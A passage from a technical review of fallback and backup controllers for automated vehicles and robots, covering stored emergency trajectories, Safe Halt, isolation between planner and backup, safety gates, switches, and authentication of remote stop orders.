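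These results support the logic of the proof more than its use in real traffic. One system controlled every aircraft, so it didn't have to predict the behavior of aircraft outside its control, and the check could use the same flight model as the simulation. Computing time could also be a problem. The team's laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated 15 aircraft one after another, each minute of predicted flight would take about 16 s to compute, while the system makes a new decision every 2 s. Faster code would help. A late check does not endanger the aircraft, because the old sequence remains in the buffer, but the planner would lose control more often.

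### Storing commands or storing a path

In Black-Box Simplex, the backup follows stored commands, such as "accelerate at 1 m/s² to the left". Playing back commands is open-loop control, so nothing corrects the machine if it drifts. Mehmood and colleagues studied the effect on the seven robots by assuming that each robot's position and speed could be wrong by 0.1. An error of 0.1 in speed adds 0.1 to the position error every second, so after the 12 steps of 0.3 s in a sequence, a robot could be 0.46 from its predicted position. Two robots could be almost 1 closer together than planned, which is more than half the minimum permitted distance. The check can allow for this, and the extra calculation took only about 2 ms, but it then rejects sequences that would probably have been safe.

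The alternative is to store the path and let the tracking layer steer the vehicle along it. Feedback then keeps the position error small however long the manoeuvre lasts. This requires that the tracking layer and the position measurement both still work after the hand-over. Most designers would probably accept that requirement on a motorway bend, where half a metre matters.

### Safe Halt

Safe Halt, the fallback for the German research project UNICARagil, is the most fully documented design of this kind. The publicly funded project built four driverless prototypes for city traffic: a private car, a taxi, a delivery van and a minibus. Ackermann developed and tested Safe Halt in a thesis.

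The planner sends Safe Halt a list of points that leads from the vehicle's current position to a stopping place. Each point has a position, a heading and a maximum speed. The heading is necessary because each wheel of the prototypes steers separately, so the vehicles can travel at an angle or sideways. A vehicle moving sideways needs a corridor as wide as the vehicle is long.

The maximum speed depends on distance along the path, not on time. If the vehicle has to wait for someone to cross, a timetable that puts it at the 20 m mark after 4 s becomes useless, but a limit of 1 m/s over a speed bump at that mark still applies. Ackermann calls a trajectory without fixed times *implicit*.

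The speed profile starts with firm braking, at up to 4 m/s², during which the vehicle stays in its own lane so that other drivers have time to react. The vehicle then continues at a creep speed and finally stops gently. Ackermann does not specify the creep speed, which must be high enough to avoid surprising the traffic behind and to get the vehicle out of the way quickly, but low enough for Safe Halt's sensors to monitor the path properly.

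The creep phase lets the vehicle reach a better stopping place than the spot where the fault happened. The planner is supposed to weigh the risk of driving to a place against the risk of standing there. Stopping in the lane keeps the manoeuvre short but leaves the vehicle in traffic, while a side street may be safer to stand in but takes longer to reach. The concept depends on this comparison, but Ackermann notes that engineers still lack a way to measure either risk.

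#### Slowing down without leaving the path

After the hand-over, Safe Halt may drive more slowly than the planner's limit, but it must not leave the path. It has its own radar and ultrasonic sensors, which it uses only to look for obstacles. Each time new data arrives, it carries out the following steps:

1. It discards objects that are farther away than the vehicle's braking distance plus a safety margin.
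2. It discards stationary objects that are too far from the path to matter.
3. It calculates the strip of road that the vehicle will cover, which is wider at higher speeds, and checks whether any remaining object overlaps it.
4. If one does, it calculates the deceleration needed to match the object's speed before reaching it.

The deceleration is

a = (v² − v₀²) / 2d

where v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ is the object's speed along the path and d is the distance available. A vehicle creeping at 3 m/s towards a stationary object with 5 m to spare needs to brake at 0.9 m/s².

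Safe Halt ignores an object until the deceleration required reaches a set minimum, so that the vehicle doesn't slow down for things that are still far away. It also limits deceleration to a set maximum, because radar sometimes reports objects that do not exist, and braking hard for one could destabilise the vehicle or even roll it over. If the object is real and the vehicle needs to brake harder than the maximum, the vehicle will hit it. Designers have to choose the maximum before they know whether the vehicle will brake for a false object or brake too little for a real one.

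If the obstacle moves away, the vehicle speeds up again, within the planner's limit. Otherwise, it waits behind the obstacle. Safe Halt cannot drive round a parked van, and it assumes that the planner chose a passable path. A remote operator may have to resolve the situation.

#### What the tests covered

Ackermann ran Safe Halt in a simulator, on the embedded computer intended for the vehicle, and in the prototypes. The software had to issue a new trajectory at least once every 100 ms. Each calculation took about 20 ms, and most trajectories arrived on time, but a few were late because the software did not run on real-time hardware. Ackermann counts the requirement as met, but the delays need fixing because the controller's main virtue is predictability.

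The obstacles in the prototype tests were a BMW i3, another UNICARagil vehicle and a soft target shaped like the back of a car. In one test, the prototype stopped well short of the soft target, then drove on towards the end of its path when the testers pulled the target away. Ackermann tested the more critical situations only in simulation.

In the finished system, Safe Halt did not signal the end of its manoeuvre to the rest of the vehicle, and it did not yet switch on the hazard lights and warning displays. Neither function is difficult to add in principle, but a vehicle that brakes in traffic without hazard lights creates a new danger.

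None of the tests included a hand-over, which is a more serious gap. The prototypes' automated driving mode was not ready, so each test began with the vehicle standing still and Safe Halt already in control. The emergency trajectory first had to accelerate the vehicle to a test speed. In the test drive that Ackermann plots in detail, the speed limit never exceeded 1.4 m/s, a brisk walk, over a path of about 30 m. The tests show that Safe Halt can follow a path and stop for an obstacle, but not that it can take over a moving vehicle, which is its purpose.

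Ackermann began with the hypothesis that Safe Halt would make an automated driving system fail-safe "without any limitations", and ended by identifying four:

- The planner compresses the trajectory before sending it, and leaves out the direction of travel at each point. When Safe Halt fills in the path between the points, the result can swing from side to side. Ackermann recommends adding the direction.
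- Safe Halt depends on other components. It needs to know where the vehicle is, and it needs a working tracking layer and actuators. It also cannot activate itself, so a monitoring system has to do that.
- The emergency trajectory may not match the one that the vehicle is following at the moment of the hand-over. If they are far apart, the change can itself be dangerous, so some component must compare them throughout normal driving.
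- Safe Halt cannot recognise traffic lights or work out who has right of way. The planner must therefore never choose an emergency path that crosses a set of traffic lights, which in a city may rule out many of the better stopping places.

The second limitation matters less if most faults occur in perception and planning, as Ackermann assumes, because Safe Halt can cope with a complete failure of the planner and an almost complete failure of the main sensing system, as long as the vehicle can still measure its own position and motion. The third limitation is harder to accept because it applies to every hand-over. Black-Box Simplex avoids it by requiring each emergency sequence to begin with the planner's own next command, so the two plans match at the point where they separate. Safe Halt has no equivalent rule or proof by induction, and only requires the planner to supply a suitable emergency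 trajectory at all times.

### Blind and preset stops

According to Ackermann, the other fallback designs he reviewed either use the vehicle's main sensors or rely on worst-case predictions. If those sensors fail, only the second option remains, and the vehicle stops without sensing its surroundings.

Magdici and Althoff (2016) made such stops safer by using two kinds of prediction. Their planner chooses its normal trajectory based on what other road users will most likely do, then computes an emergency trajectory that avoids every position they *could* reach. Pek and Althoff (2018) made these trajectories fast enough to compute for real driving and less jerky for passengers. Ackermann objects that the predictions are not updated once the manoeuvre has begun. The approach therefore suits a short stop but becomes riskier on a longer drive to a better stopping place.

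Other designs use the vehicle's last information differently. In a design by Xue and colleagues (2019), a vehicle that loses its sensors replaces the road users it last detected with virtual ones that behave as badly as possible while it stops. Svensson and colleagues (2018) planned stops that end outside the flow of traffic if possible. Their method offers better stopping places but covers fewer faults, because it assumes that the fallback can still use the sensor data.

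All these designs still need electricity. Beyerer and colleagues (2019) addressed total electrical failure. While the vehicle is working, it calculates a brake pressure that suits the current situation and holds it in reserve, then applies it if the power fails. The stored manoeuvre is only a brake pressure, and no software has to run after the failure. Safe Halt cannot deal with this fault because it needs working actuators. But brake pressure alone cannot steer a vehicle round a bend, so the preset stop is best used as a last resort behind a more capable backup.

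| Design | What it stores | What it can change after the hand-over |
|---|---|---|
| Black-Box Simplex | A list of commands | Nothing, unless the planner resumes |
| Vaskov and colleagues | A trajectory that ends in braking | Small tracking corrections |
| Pek and Althoff | A short stop that avoids all predicted positions | No response to new obstacles |
| Safe Halt | A path with maximum speeds | Its speed, using its own sensors |
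| Beyerer and colleagues | A brake pressure | Nothing |

Kodiak's fallback is harder to classify. Duvallet describes a carefully planned manoeuvre that ends in a safe location, which suggests a longer path than a stop in the lane, but he does not explain whether the truck watches for obstacles on the way. Kodiak tests the manoeuvre in simulation and by deliberately causing faults on a test track, including on curves and near objects, so it has at least tried the step that was missing from the Safe Halt tests. Duvallet gives no results, though, and his account is a company's description of its own product.

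### How a stored trajectory ages

A stored path still describes the road well throughout the manoeuvre, but information about people goes out of date within seconds. A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when the planner stops, and braking at 4 m/s², needs 15/4 = 3.75 s and 15²/(2 × 4) = 28 m to come to rest. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 5.6 m in that time. If the car follows its trajectory without checking for people, anyone within 5.6 m of its path near the stopping point could walk in front of it before it stops.

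The danger zone is narrower close to the car, because the car gets there sooner:

| Distance along the path | Time until the car arrives | Space to keep clear on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.7 s | 1.1 m |
| 20 m | 1.7 s | 2.6 m |
| 25 m | 2.5 s | 3.8 m |
| 28 m | 3.75 s | 5.6 m |

A car 2 m wide covers 56 m² of road during the stop. The strips on either side add 105 m², so a blind stop needs nearly three times as much clear space as the car covers. The clear space has to be more than 13 m wide at the stopping point, wider than many city streets.

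Any delay before the hand-over makes the information older. If a frozen planner goes unnoticed for half a second, the pedestrian moves another 0.75 m and the car travels 7.5 m closer. A buffer that starts to brake as soon as no new sequence arrives avoids this delay. Safe Halt instead waits for a signal from the monitoring system, because it cannot tell whether a lack of new trajectories means that the planner has failed or that the vehicle has changed to a different operating mode. In Ackermann's solution, Safe Halt reports when it last received a trajectory so that the monitoring system can decide.

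Planning for the literal worst case would make city driving almost impossible. If people are walking along a pavement 1 m from the car's path, a pedestrian could cover that metre in 0.67 s, so the car would have to be able to stop in that time. Braking at 4 m/s², it could drive no faster than 2.7 m/s, or just under 10 km/h. Vaskov and colleagues acknowledge that more cautious predictions leave less free space in which to plan. A car that drives at normal speeds has to assume that most people on the pavement will stay there, and a blind stop relies on that assumption until the car is at rest.

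Independent sensing lets the car respond if the assumption is wrong. During the first, hard phase of braking, this helps only if the controller allows the car to brake harder than it already is. If the car can increase its deceleration to 8 m/s² when someone steps out, a stop from 15 m/s takes 1.9 s and 14 m, and the pedestrian's reach falls to 2.8 m.

The saving is much larger in the creep phase. Suppose the car brakes to 3 m/s and then creeps another 50 m to a lay-by. The braking takes 3 s and the creeping almost 17 s, so by the end the information in the buffer is about 20 s old. In that time, a pedestrian could have walked 30 m. No planner could guarantee 30 m of clear space on both sides of a city street, so the car cannot safely make this trip blind.

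If the backup has its own sensors, the car only has to be able to stop for whatever they detect now. At 3 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 s and braking at 4 m/s², it needs 2 m and about 1 s to stop, during which the pedestrian moves 1.6 m. If those sensors have failed as well, a UNICARagil vehicle whose planner has been deliberately shut down can only brake immediately and stop wherever it is.

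## How is the backup kept independent of the planner?

A stored trajectory and a sound controller are useless if the fault that stops the planner also stops the backup. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event disables two supposedly independent components.

Suppose that the planner and the backup each fail with a probability of 0.0001 in any hour. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with a probability of

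0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

If 1% of the failures have a cause that disables both the planner and the backup, the probability of such a failure is 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001 an hour, a hundred times higher than the probability of losing both through independent failures. A fleet of 1,000 trucks, each driving 3,000 hours a year, would then lose both about three times a year instead of once in 33 years.

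If shared causes account for 1% of failures, making the faults that affect only the backup ten times rarer would reduce double failures by less than 1%. Independent faults that happen to coincide would be the bigger risk only if shared causes made up less than 0.01% of failures. The 1% share is an assumption, and the true share is hard to measure because double failures are so rare.

### What the two sides can share

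| Shared part | How one fault reaches both sides | What removes or limits the link |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | A crash stops both, or a busy planner delays the backup | A second processor, or at least reserved cores |
| Memory | The planner overwrites the backup's data or slows its access to them | Separate memory, or boundaries that the hardware enforces |
| Power | A short circuit or a blown fuse turns both off | Two supplies, isolated so that a short in one cannot drain the other |
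| Clock | Both controllers and the watchdog measure time wrongly | Separate oscillators |
| Network | The planner floods the wiring with messages or sends false ones | Separate wiring, or a gateway that limits who can send what |
| Sensors | Dirt or glare hides the same obstacle from both | Different kinds of sensor in different places |
| State estimate | A wrong position makes the planned path and the backup's corrections wrong together | A second estimate, for example from wheel speeds and inertial sensors |
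| Actuators | A jammed steering motor leaves both without steering | A second motor or brake circuit |
| Software tools | A faulty compiler, library or update puts the same defect in both | Different tools and separate updates |

Actuators are the hardest part to separate, since both controllers have to move the same wheels. Separation most easily goes wrong in software. Koopman, Wagner and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, a patent assigned to Carnegie Mellon University, that running the same program on two computers does little against design faults, because the same defect will stop both copies at once. Two different programs would avoid this, but each would have to meet the full safety standard, and engineers may not know how to write even one driving program that meets it.

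*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes a similar point about learned components and favours pairing different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. A simple backup already has different code from the planner, but it can still share the planner's assumptions, for instance if both take road friction from the same table.

### Partitions on one chip

In many early Simplex designs, the planner, the backup and the switch ran on the same processor under the same operating system. Such a design protects the machine only from errors in the planner's own logic, as *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) points out. For example, a fault in the operating system can crash the backup or the switch (*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, 2017). The safety proof then no longer applies, because it assumes that both run in every cycle.

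A hypervisor gives more protection without requiring a second computer. It is a small program that runs directly on the chip, underneath the operating systems, and gives each one its own processor cores, memory and devices. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) built two machines that each use a commercial hypervisor called CLARE to split one chip into a partition for neural networks and a partition for safety functions.

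The first was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely from the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm and must be balanced upright. A neural network balanced it, so the experiment tested isolation more than the separation of planning from stability. The network ran under Linux on three cores. The backup and the switch ran on one core under a real-time operating system, designed to run each task on schedule. Linux had no direct access to the sensors or the motor. Every 4 ms, the safety partition sent Linux the pendulum's state and read back the network's latest command.

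The switch ran every 2 ms and checked whether the pendulum was still in the recoverable set and whether the network's command was fresh, since an old command meant that Linux had missed its deadline. When the team pushed the pendulum, the network drove it towards instability, and the backup took over and brought it back near its balance point.

Over 10,000 samples, the complete exchange with the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms, leaving as little as 0.02 ms of the 4 ms period, but a late command would only cause an unnecessary hand-over. Nesti and colleagues left out the one-cycle prediction that the safety proof requires, partly to save computing time. They relied instead on a cautious estimate of the recoverable set, and report that the omission never caused problems in their tests.

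The second machine was a four-wheeled rover that drove a 20 m course through the laboratory's corridors. Its safety partition alone controlled the lidar (a laser distance sensor) and the connection to the motors. The other partition had the camera and the internet connection. The partitions exchanged data through two one-way buffers, so neither could write where the other wrote.

As the rover approached an obstacle, the switch limited the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s and then to 1 m/s. When the rover got closer still, the switch stopped it until a person re-enabled the network. When the team threw a cardboard box in the rover's path, the stop command came within one 100 ms cycle.

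In a simulated attack, an outsider doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The rover weaved, but the safety partition slowed it near the walls, and the rover finished the course without hitting anything. The outsider used an input the team had built for this purpose, so the test showed that the speed limiter worked but didn't test whether the hypervisor would withstand an attacker who had taken over Linux and tried to reach the other partition.

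Both partitions also depended on one chip and one hypervisor, and on the rover both ran the same version of Ubuntu Linux, so a defect in that version could affect both. Three of the seven authors have ties to Accelerat, the company behind CLARE. The experiments do not compare CLARE with another hypervisor or with separate computers. The stated reason for using a single chip is that small robots often lack the space and power for two.

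The University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* describes a drone whose single processor is similarly divided. The drone keeps flying after an attack kills its flight controller, and returns home if the trusted side of the processor detects a suspicious change to the flight plan.

### A separate safety processor

In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) set out to protect against faults in the operating system and the processor as well. Their design puts the backup and the switch on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure. The planner runs on the ordinary processor, so the FPGA is unaffected if that processor crashes.

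The design tolerated faults that Bak and colleagues injected into the control software and operating system of an inverted pendulum. They also applied the design to a heart pacemaker and compared the pacemaker's guarantees with those of an earlier model. In the industrial case study *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, Bak (2009) used model checking, an exhaustive search of a design's possible states, to verify the switch's logic before generating the circuit from it.

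A second processor can be on the same board as the first. Wen and Tan (2026) built an emergency stop with two channels on different kinds of processor for *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, a master's thesis with Volvo Group as industrial partner. A design fault in one processor is less likely to affect the other, but both are on the same evaluation board.

Control can move between processors very quickly. The prototype in *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* detected that a unit had failed, started a fallback on the other unit and restored the controller's internal state within 5 ms. A truck at 29 m/s travels about 15 cm in that time.

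*Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* proposes a cheaper alternative that keeps one processor and restarts the whole system after a fault. Nothing controls the machine during the restart, though, and a truck on a bend can leave its lane in less than a second.

### Separate power and sensors

The main and backup electronics can still fail together if they share a fuse or a mounting place. Continental's press release *Just in Case* (2018) describes a second control unit that can bring an automated car to a stop if the main one fails. The second unit also controls the airbags, so it already has its own energy reserve and a crashproof location. That reserve does not power the steering and brakes, which also need a second supply. The press release contains no test results.

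In Continental's design, the two units monitor each other, and either can stop the car if the other fails. Without monitoring, a backup could fail unnoticed because it is idle most of the time. If it had a failure probability of 0.0001 an hour and was checked every 1,000 hours, a deliberate order to disable the planner would have about a 5% chance of leaving the car without a controller, because the backup would already have failed. Checking it before each 10-hour trip would reduce that chance to about 0.05%, and continuous monitoring would reduce it further.

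Separate sensors complete the separation, as with Safe Halt's own radar and ultrasound. They can still share fog, mud and a badly calibrated position.

| Arrangement | What it contains | What can still stop both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Partitions on one chip | Planner crashes, late outputs, most operating-system faults | A fault in the chip, its power supply or the hypervisor |
| Separate safety processor | The above, plus faults in the planner's processor | Loss of shared power, sensors or wiring |
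| Separate hardware, power and sensors | The above, plus a blown fuse or a blinded sensor | Actuator faults, severe weather, shared design assumptions |

The isolation a backup needs depends on why it is taking over. If someone deliberately orders a working planner to be disabled, a partition may be enough, because the hardware is probably intact. A partition would not be enough if a truck's computer caught fire. If an attacker controls the planner, they may be able to reach the backup through any component the two share.

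### Gates that turn bad output into silence

Isolation keeps the backup running but does not stop a faulty planner from sending dangerous commands. Ideally, the planner would be fail-silent, meaning it would produce either correct output or none. A learned planner may instead fail arbitrarily, issuing wrong commands with high confidence.

The patent's solution is to put a simple checker, called a safety gate, behind the planner. In each cycle, the gate does the following:

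1. It receives a proposed trajectory from the planner.
2. It simulates the trajectory on a grid map, in which each cell is either free or occupied, and rejects it if it crosses an occupied cell.
3. It checks that the trajectory stays within limits on acceleration and steering from which the vehicle could still change over to its emergency trajectory.
4. It passes the trajectory on if both tests succeed, and otherwise sends nothing.

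The planner and the gate together are fail-silent, even though the planner alone is not. The gate has to be trustworthy, but it can be much simpler than the planner because checking a path is easier than finding one. The gate may also fail, as long as it stops sending output when it does.

Koopman and colleagues treat the emergency trajectory the same way. It comes from a second planner that plans only stops, may also fail arbitrarily, and has its own gate. That gate manages the trajectory buffer, retests the stored trajectory every cycle, and limits how long the vehicle can take to stop.

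A component called the priority selector then sends the main planner's output to the vehicle's controls, or the emergency output if the main planner produces none. If neither channel produces output, the selector triggers a basic stop, which means braking with the throttle closed in a car and might mean deploying a parachute in an aircraft.

The patent lists what happens when each part fails. If the main planner malfunctions, the vehicle follows its emergency trajectory to the side of the road. If the gate for emergency trajectories fails in the planning stage, the main planner's gate also stops producing output, because it no longer receives the limits for its third step. Each listed failure ends in a stop, though not always the best one. In one case, the part that executes the main trajectory fails, but the emergency planner is not notified. It keeps submitting plans until its time runs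 out, and the vehicle makes a basic stop when a controlled one was possible.

Like Caroline's parking brake, the basic stop cannot steer the vehicle. The gates have a more serious weakness because, in the patent's example, both planners and both of their gates receive the same map from one perception stage. If that stage misses a pedestrian, the planner may choose a path through a cell that appears empty, and both gates will accept it. Koopman and colleagues assume for their discussion that the map contains every obstacle. On a real road, this is the assumption that most needs checking with a second set of sensors.

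An operator can deliberately hand over control by closing the planner's gate, which disables the planner. Components downstream treat any loss of planner output the same way, so they react as they would to a failed check. The planner does not have to act on the order, or even receive it.

### Building the switch

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the monitor, which watches for an approaching violation, from the decision logic, which selects the command that reaches the machine. The monitor can be placed almost anywhere, but the decision logic must come after the last point at which the planner can send a command.

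The simplest monitor is a watchdog timer, a countdown that each heartbeat from the planner resets. If it reaches zero, the switch hands control to the backup. Suppose the planner sends a heartbeat every 0.1 s and the watchdog allows 0.3 s between heartbeats. A truck at 29 m/s covers 8.7 m before the hand-over begins, and the recoverable set has to include that distance. A shorter limit reduces the distance but causes more false alarms.

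A heartbeat can also continue after the planner has stopped doing useful work, for example if a separate part of the program sends it. Nesti and colleagues avoid this problem by checking the age of the planner's output. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) goes further and measures how long the control program takes to run. An FPGA hands control to the backup if the program runs for too long or too short a time, because altered code rarely takes exactly as long as the original. On a test pendulum, this method could detect timing changes as small as 0.6 µs.

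That method relies on control code that takes almost the same time in every cycle. Nesti and colleagues point out that neural networks on graphics processors have highly variable delays. A watchdog for a learned planner therefore has to allow a wide range of timings, so it can catch a frozen planner but probably not one that has been subtly altered.

#### Loss of signal

There are two ways to wire a button that disables the planner. In the first, the button sends a "stop" signal, and the planner stays in control until the signal arrives. A cut cable then disables the button without anyone noticing. In the second, the planner may drive only while a "permitted" signal is present, and pressing the button interrupts that signal. A cut cable, a dead transmitter or a failed power supply then has the same effect as pressing the button.

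The second arrangement is safer because only the backup has to work at the critical moment. Caroline's emergency circuit used this principle. The drawback is that any loose connector stops the vehicle.

Handing over whenever the data link is lost may be impractical over radio, because a truck that did so would stop in tunnels and anyone with a jammer could halt it. A designer might let the truck continue for a limited time without a link, but a remote operator could not stop it during that time, so no time limit removes both problems.

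#### Arbitration at the actuator

A hand-over also fails if the planner can still send commands to the brakes and steering after the switch has rejected it. The surest remedy is to give the planner no direct connection to them. On Nesti's rover, only the safety partition could reach the motors, and in Mohan's prototype the planner's commands had to pass through the FPGA. Alternatively, each actuator's own electronics can accept commands from both the planner and the backup, and give the backup fixed priority once the planner loses permission.

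If all commands go through the backup's computer and that computer fails, a healthy planner also loses the actuators and cannot bring the machine to rest. In Continental's arrangement, either unit can stop the car, so both need a route to the actuators. The planner then has its own physical path, and there must be a way to block it. A selector in the actuator's electronics can do this, but those electronics must be verified as carefully as the switch, and they need a default for when neither input carries a signal. The default for brakes might be a moderate pressure, but there is no equally good default for steering on a bend.

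### Who may give the order

A hand-over order can come from an automatic monitor, someone on board or a remote operator. The monitor's order travels over internal wiring, so protecting it mainly means keeping other devices off that wiring. An occupant's button can be wired directly to the switch, with no software in between. Anyone on board can press it, but it can only disable the planner.

A remote order is easier to forge. Koopman and colleagues provide an optional extra channel for equipment such as wireless stop transmitters or beacons that report where people are standing at a test site. A designer who adds such a receiver also has to decide which signals it will accept as genuine.

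Mohan and colleagues describe several attacks on control systems. Researchers from the University of Washington exploited weaknesses in a car's internal network, the CAN bus, and could disable the brakes or stop the engine regardless of what the driver did. In Australia, a former employee used stolen radio equipment to send commands to sewage works that he had helped to install. The sewage incidents looked like malfunctions at first, and the alarms that should have revealed them did not reach the central computer.

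The usual defence against forged orders is a message authentication code. The operator's equipment and the vehicle share a secret key. The sender combines the key with the order and a running number to calculate a short code, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check it. Someone without the key cannot produce a valid code, and the running number lets the receiver reject a genuine order that an attacker has recorded and sent again. The vehicle must store its key on the backup's side, where the planner's software cannot read it.

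Authentication identifies the equipment rather than the person using it, so it would not have stopped a thief with a working transmitter. The operator must also be able to cancel a stolen key. Designers can limit the damage further by restricting the remote order to disabling the planner. Returning control to the planner should require stronger proof, such as a person at the vehicle. A company could require two people to approve any order that affects a whole fleet, since a forged order might otherwise stop hundreds of trucks in traffic at once.

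An attacker could also compromise both the planner and the backup through software updates. Mohan and colleagues assume that only trusted engineers can access the safety hardware and that nobody updates it remotely, but many vehicles now receive updates wirelessly. If the planner and the backup share an update server and a signing key, an attacker who steals that key can alter both, even if they have separate processors and power supplies.

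An attacker may also want to suppress a genuine order. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged industrial motors by running them outside their normal speed range while making the operators' screens show everything working correctly. A compromised planner could similarly report that it had shut down while continuing to drive. Confirmation that the planner is off should therefore come from the switch or the actuators, which can report which system's commands they are carrying out.

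## Can a simple controller start anything new?

Once the switch has confirmed that the planner is off, the operator needs to know what the machine might still do. A simple backup controller is appealing partly because it seems unable to start anything on its own. It can steer and brake, but it cannot choose a destination or decide to overtake. If that is right, the machine makes no new decisions after the hand-over, even though it keeps moving for a while.

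### The argument

No published work seems to set this argument out in full, so the version here is a reconstruction. It has four premises:

- The backup's control law, the rule that turns measurements into commands, stays the same during operation.
- Every reference that the backup may follow passed a check before the hand-over.
- Only the backup can send commands to the actuators.
- The backup reads nothing from the disabled planner.

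Write the control law as u = κ(x, r), where x is the state that the sensors report, r is the reference and u is the command. If X contains every state the sensors can report and R contains every checked reference, then each command after the hand-over belongs to the set

{κ(x, r) : x in X, r in R}

Engineers could describe this set before the trip began only because of the premises. A controller that kept learning would change κ, and an unchecked reference would enlarge R. A planner with its own connection to the brakes could send commands outside the set, and a planner that could still write to the backup could replace r at any time.

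Safe Halt comes close to having a control law that engineers can write down in this way. Ackermann requires Safe Halt's planning function to be deterministic, and a decision tree with seven outcomes adjusts the speed based on whether there is an object on the path and what acceleration or braking the situation calls for. However, the requirements leave several numbers open, including how far the vehicle may stray from the stored path and how hard it may accelerate. Engineers can't describe the set exactly until they choose those numbers.

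Mehmood and colleagues prove the closest published result, a safety theorem for Black-Box Simplex that likewise holds whatever the planner proposes. But the theorem concerns only safety, so it does not rule out new actions that are safe.

### New goals and new outcomes

The conclusion, read loosely, is true of almost any machine. Hobbs and colleagues describe a machine's possible commands as a set fixed in advance by the limits of its actuators, and they add that a designer can keep any control law inside this set by clamping its output. A learned planner's commands therefore also come from a set that engineers could have described beforehand, namely every steering angle and brake force the vehicle can produce. The conclusion is useful only if the backup's set is small enough, or orderly enough, for someone to check what its commands would do.

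The word "new" also has two meanings. It can mean a goal, manoeuvre or path that nobody gave the controller. The argument rules out the controller choosing one of these, because κ contains no step that compares destinations or invents a path. "New" can also mean an outcome that nobody foresaw. Familiar commands can still produce one under this argument, because the outcome also depends on the road and on other people.

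Suppose a backup controller brakes a car from 15 m/s at 4 m/s². On a dry road, the car stops after 28 m. On ice that limits braking to 1 m/s², the same command stops it after 112 m, perhaps after it has passed through a junction. The car can therefore end up somewhere nobody intended even though the backup made no new decision.

Even with an accurate model, people can verify every command sequence without anticipating what several aircraft will do together. This happened when 15 simulated F-16s flew in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed. Every command they carried out belonged to a sequence that had passed the check. The planner and the escape program were both still running, so the pattern did not come from a backup acting alone.

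Restarting after a stop is harder to classify. When Safe Halt has stopped for an obstacle and the obstacle moves away, the vehicle sets off again. This may well look like a new decision to a pedestrian who has just watched it stop. By the argument's standard it is not, because the path, speed limits and stopping place were already in the buffer. That may not reassure an operator much if they pressed a button to stop the vehicle, so designers should say whether "nothing new" allows a stationary machine to move again.

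### What the buffer can contain

A tracking controller follows a path the same way whether the path ends a trip or begins one. In the Safe Halt tests, software designed to end trips also started one from a standstill.

How much the backup could do therefore depends on what the buffer may hold. If it holds only the name of one of five manoeuvres and one of three braking levels, there are 15 possibilities. If it holds a path of 50 waypoints, 1 m apart, each at one of 41 positions spaced 5 cm apart across the road, there are 41⁵⁰, or about 10⁸⁰, possible paths.

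Most of those paths zigzag too sharply for a vehicle to follow. If each waypoint can be at most one position left or right of the previous one, slightly fewer than 10²⁵ paths remain.

| Contents of the buffer | Possibilities | Information in the choice |
|---|---|---|
| One of 5 manoeuvres at one of 3 braking levels | 15 | About 4 bits |
| 50 waypoints, at most one position sideways at each step | Just under 10²⁵ | About 83 bits |
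| 50 waypoints with no smoothness limit | About 10⁸⁰ | About 268 bits |

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so the last column measures how much of the planner's decision-making can remain in the buffer. The controller may be equally simple in all three cases. The variety is in the stored path, which the planner generated. In UNICARagil, the planner must supply a new emergency trajectory at least ten times a second.

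These counts exaggerate the practical variety, since two paths that differ by 5 cm at one waypoint are the same manoeuvre for most purposes. The counts matter mainly for testing every path in advance. At a billion paths a second, testing the smoother ones would take hundreds of millions of years. Engineers can instead prove a property of all permitted paths at once, for example that every path inside a given corridor is clear of walls. Such a proof helps only if something prevents the planner from storing a path outside the corridor.

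Safe Halt has no such barrier. Ackermann requires the planner to supply a passable path and states that "Safe Halt does not check the passability". Safe Halt checks that incoming data are plausible and is meant to discard a trajectory if the smooth curve it draws through the points is much longer than the straight lines between them. That test catches errors in the reconstruction, but a smooth path over the edge of a quay could pass it. During the drive, Safe Halt's sensors monitor the path for objects, but a missing road surface may not register as one.

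The planning algorithm in the prototypes was not yet reliable enough to use without a check. It did not fully meet the requirements to choose the stopping place with the lowest overall risk and to respect the vehicle's physical limits. It also did not always meet the requirement to keep the path, as far as possible, within the view of Safe Halt's sensors. Choosing a path outside that view also weakens the main protection against a bad path.

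### Checking the stored path

The most direct remedy is an independent checker between the planner and the buffer. Checking only for collisions would not exclude new goals. In Black-Box Simplex, a sequence that drove a car to the next town and parked it there would count as permanently safe if the car stayed within its safety limits throughout. Accepting it would be correct, because the theorem does not restrict where the car should go.

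To support the no-new-actions argument, the checker needs limits on what an emergency trajectory may be for. It could require that:

- the trajectory ends with the vehicle at rest;
- its length stays below a fixed maximum;
- its speed never rises;
- every point lies inside a permitted corridor;
- the vehicle can physically follow it.

All of these except the corridor need little more than arithmetic on the stored points and a few facts about the vehicle. They replace an open-ended list of destinations with variations on a short stop, though they do not reduce the number of paths to 15.

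The limits also exclude some good stops. Suppose the maximum length is 100 m. A car can brake from 20 m/s to 3 m/s at 4 m/s² in 49 m and creep another 50 m or so, but it cannot use a lay-by 150 m ahead. If the designer raises the limit to reach the lay-by, the planner gains more places to send the car. Every setting involves this trade-off, because the freedom to choose a better stopping place also allows the planner to choose a worse one.

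The corridor is harder to obtain because it has to come from a map or perception. Ackermann cites trajectory monitors by Stahl (2022) and by Popp and colleagues (2022) that check trajectories with the same perception system that is used to plan them, so the monitors share the weakness of the patent's safety gates.

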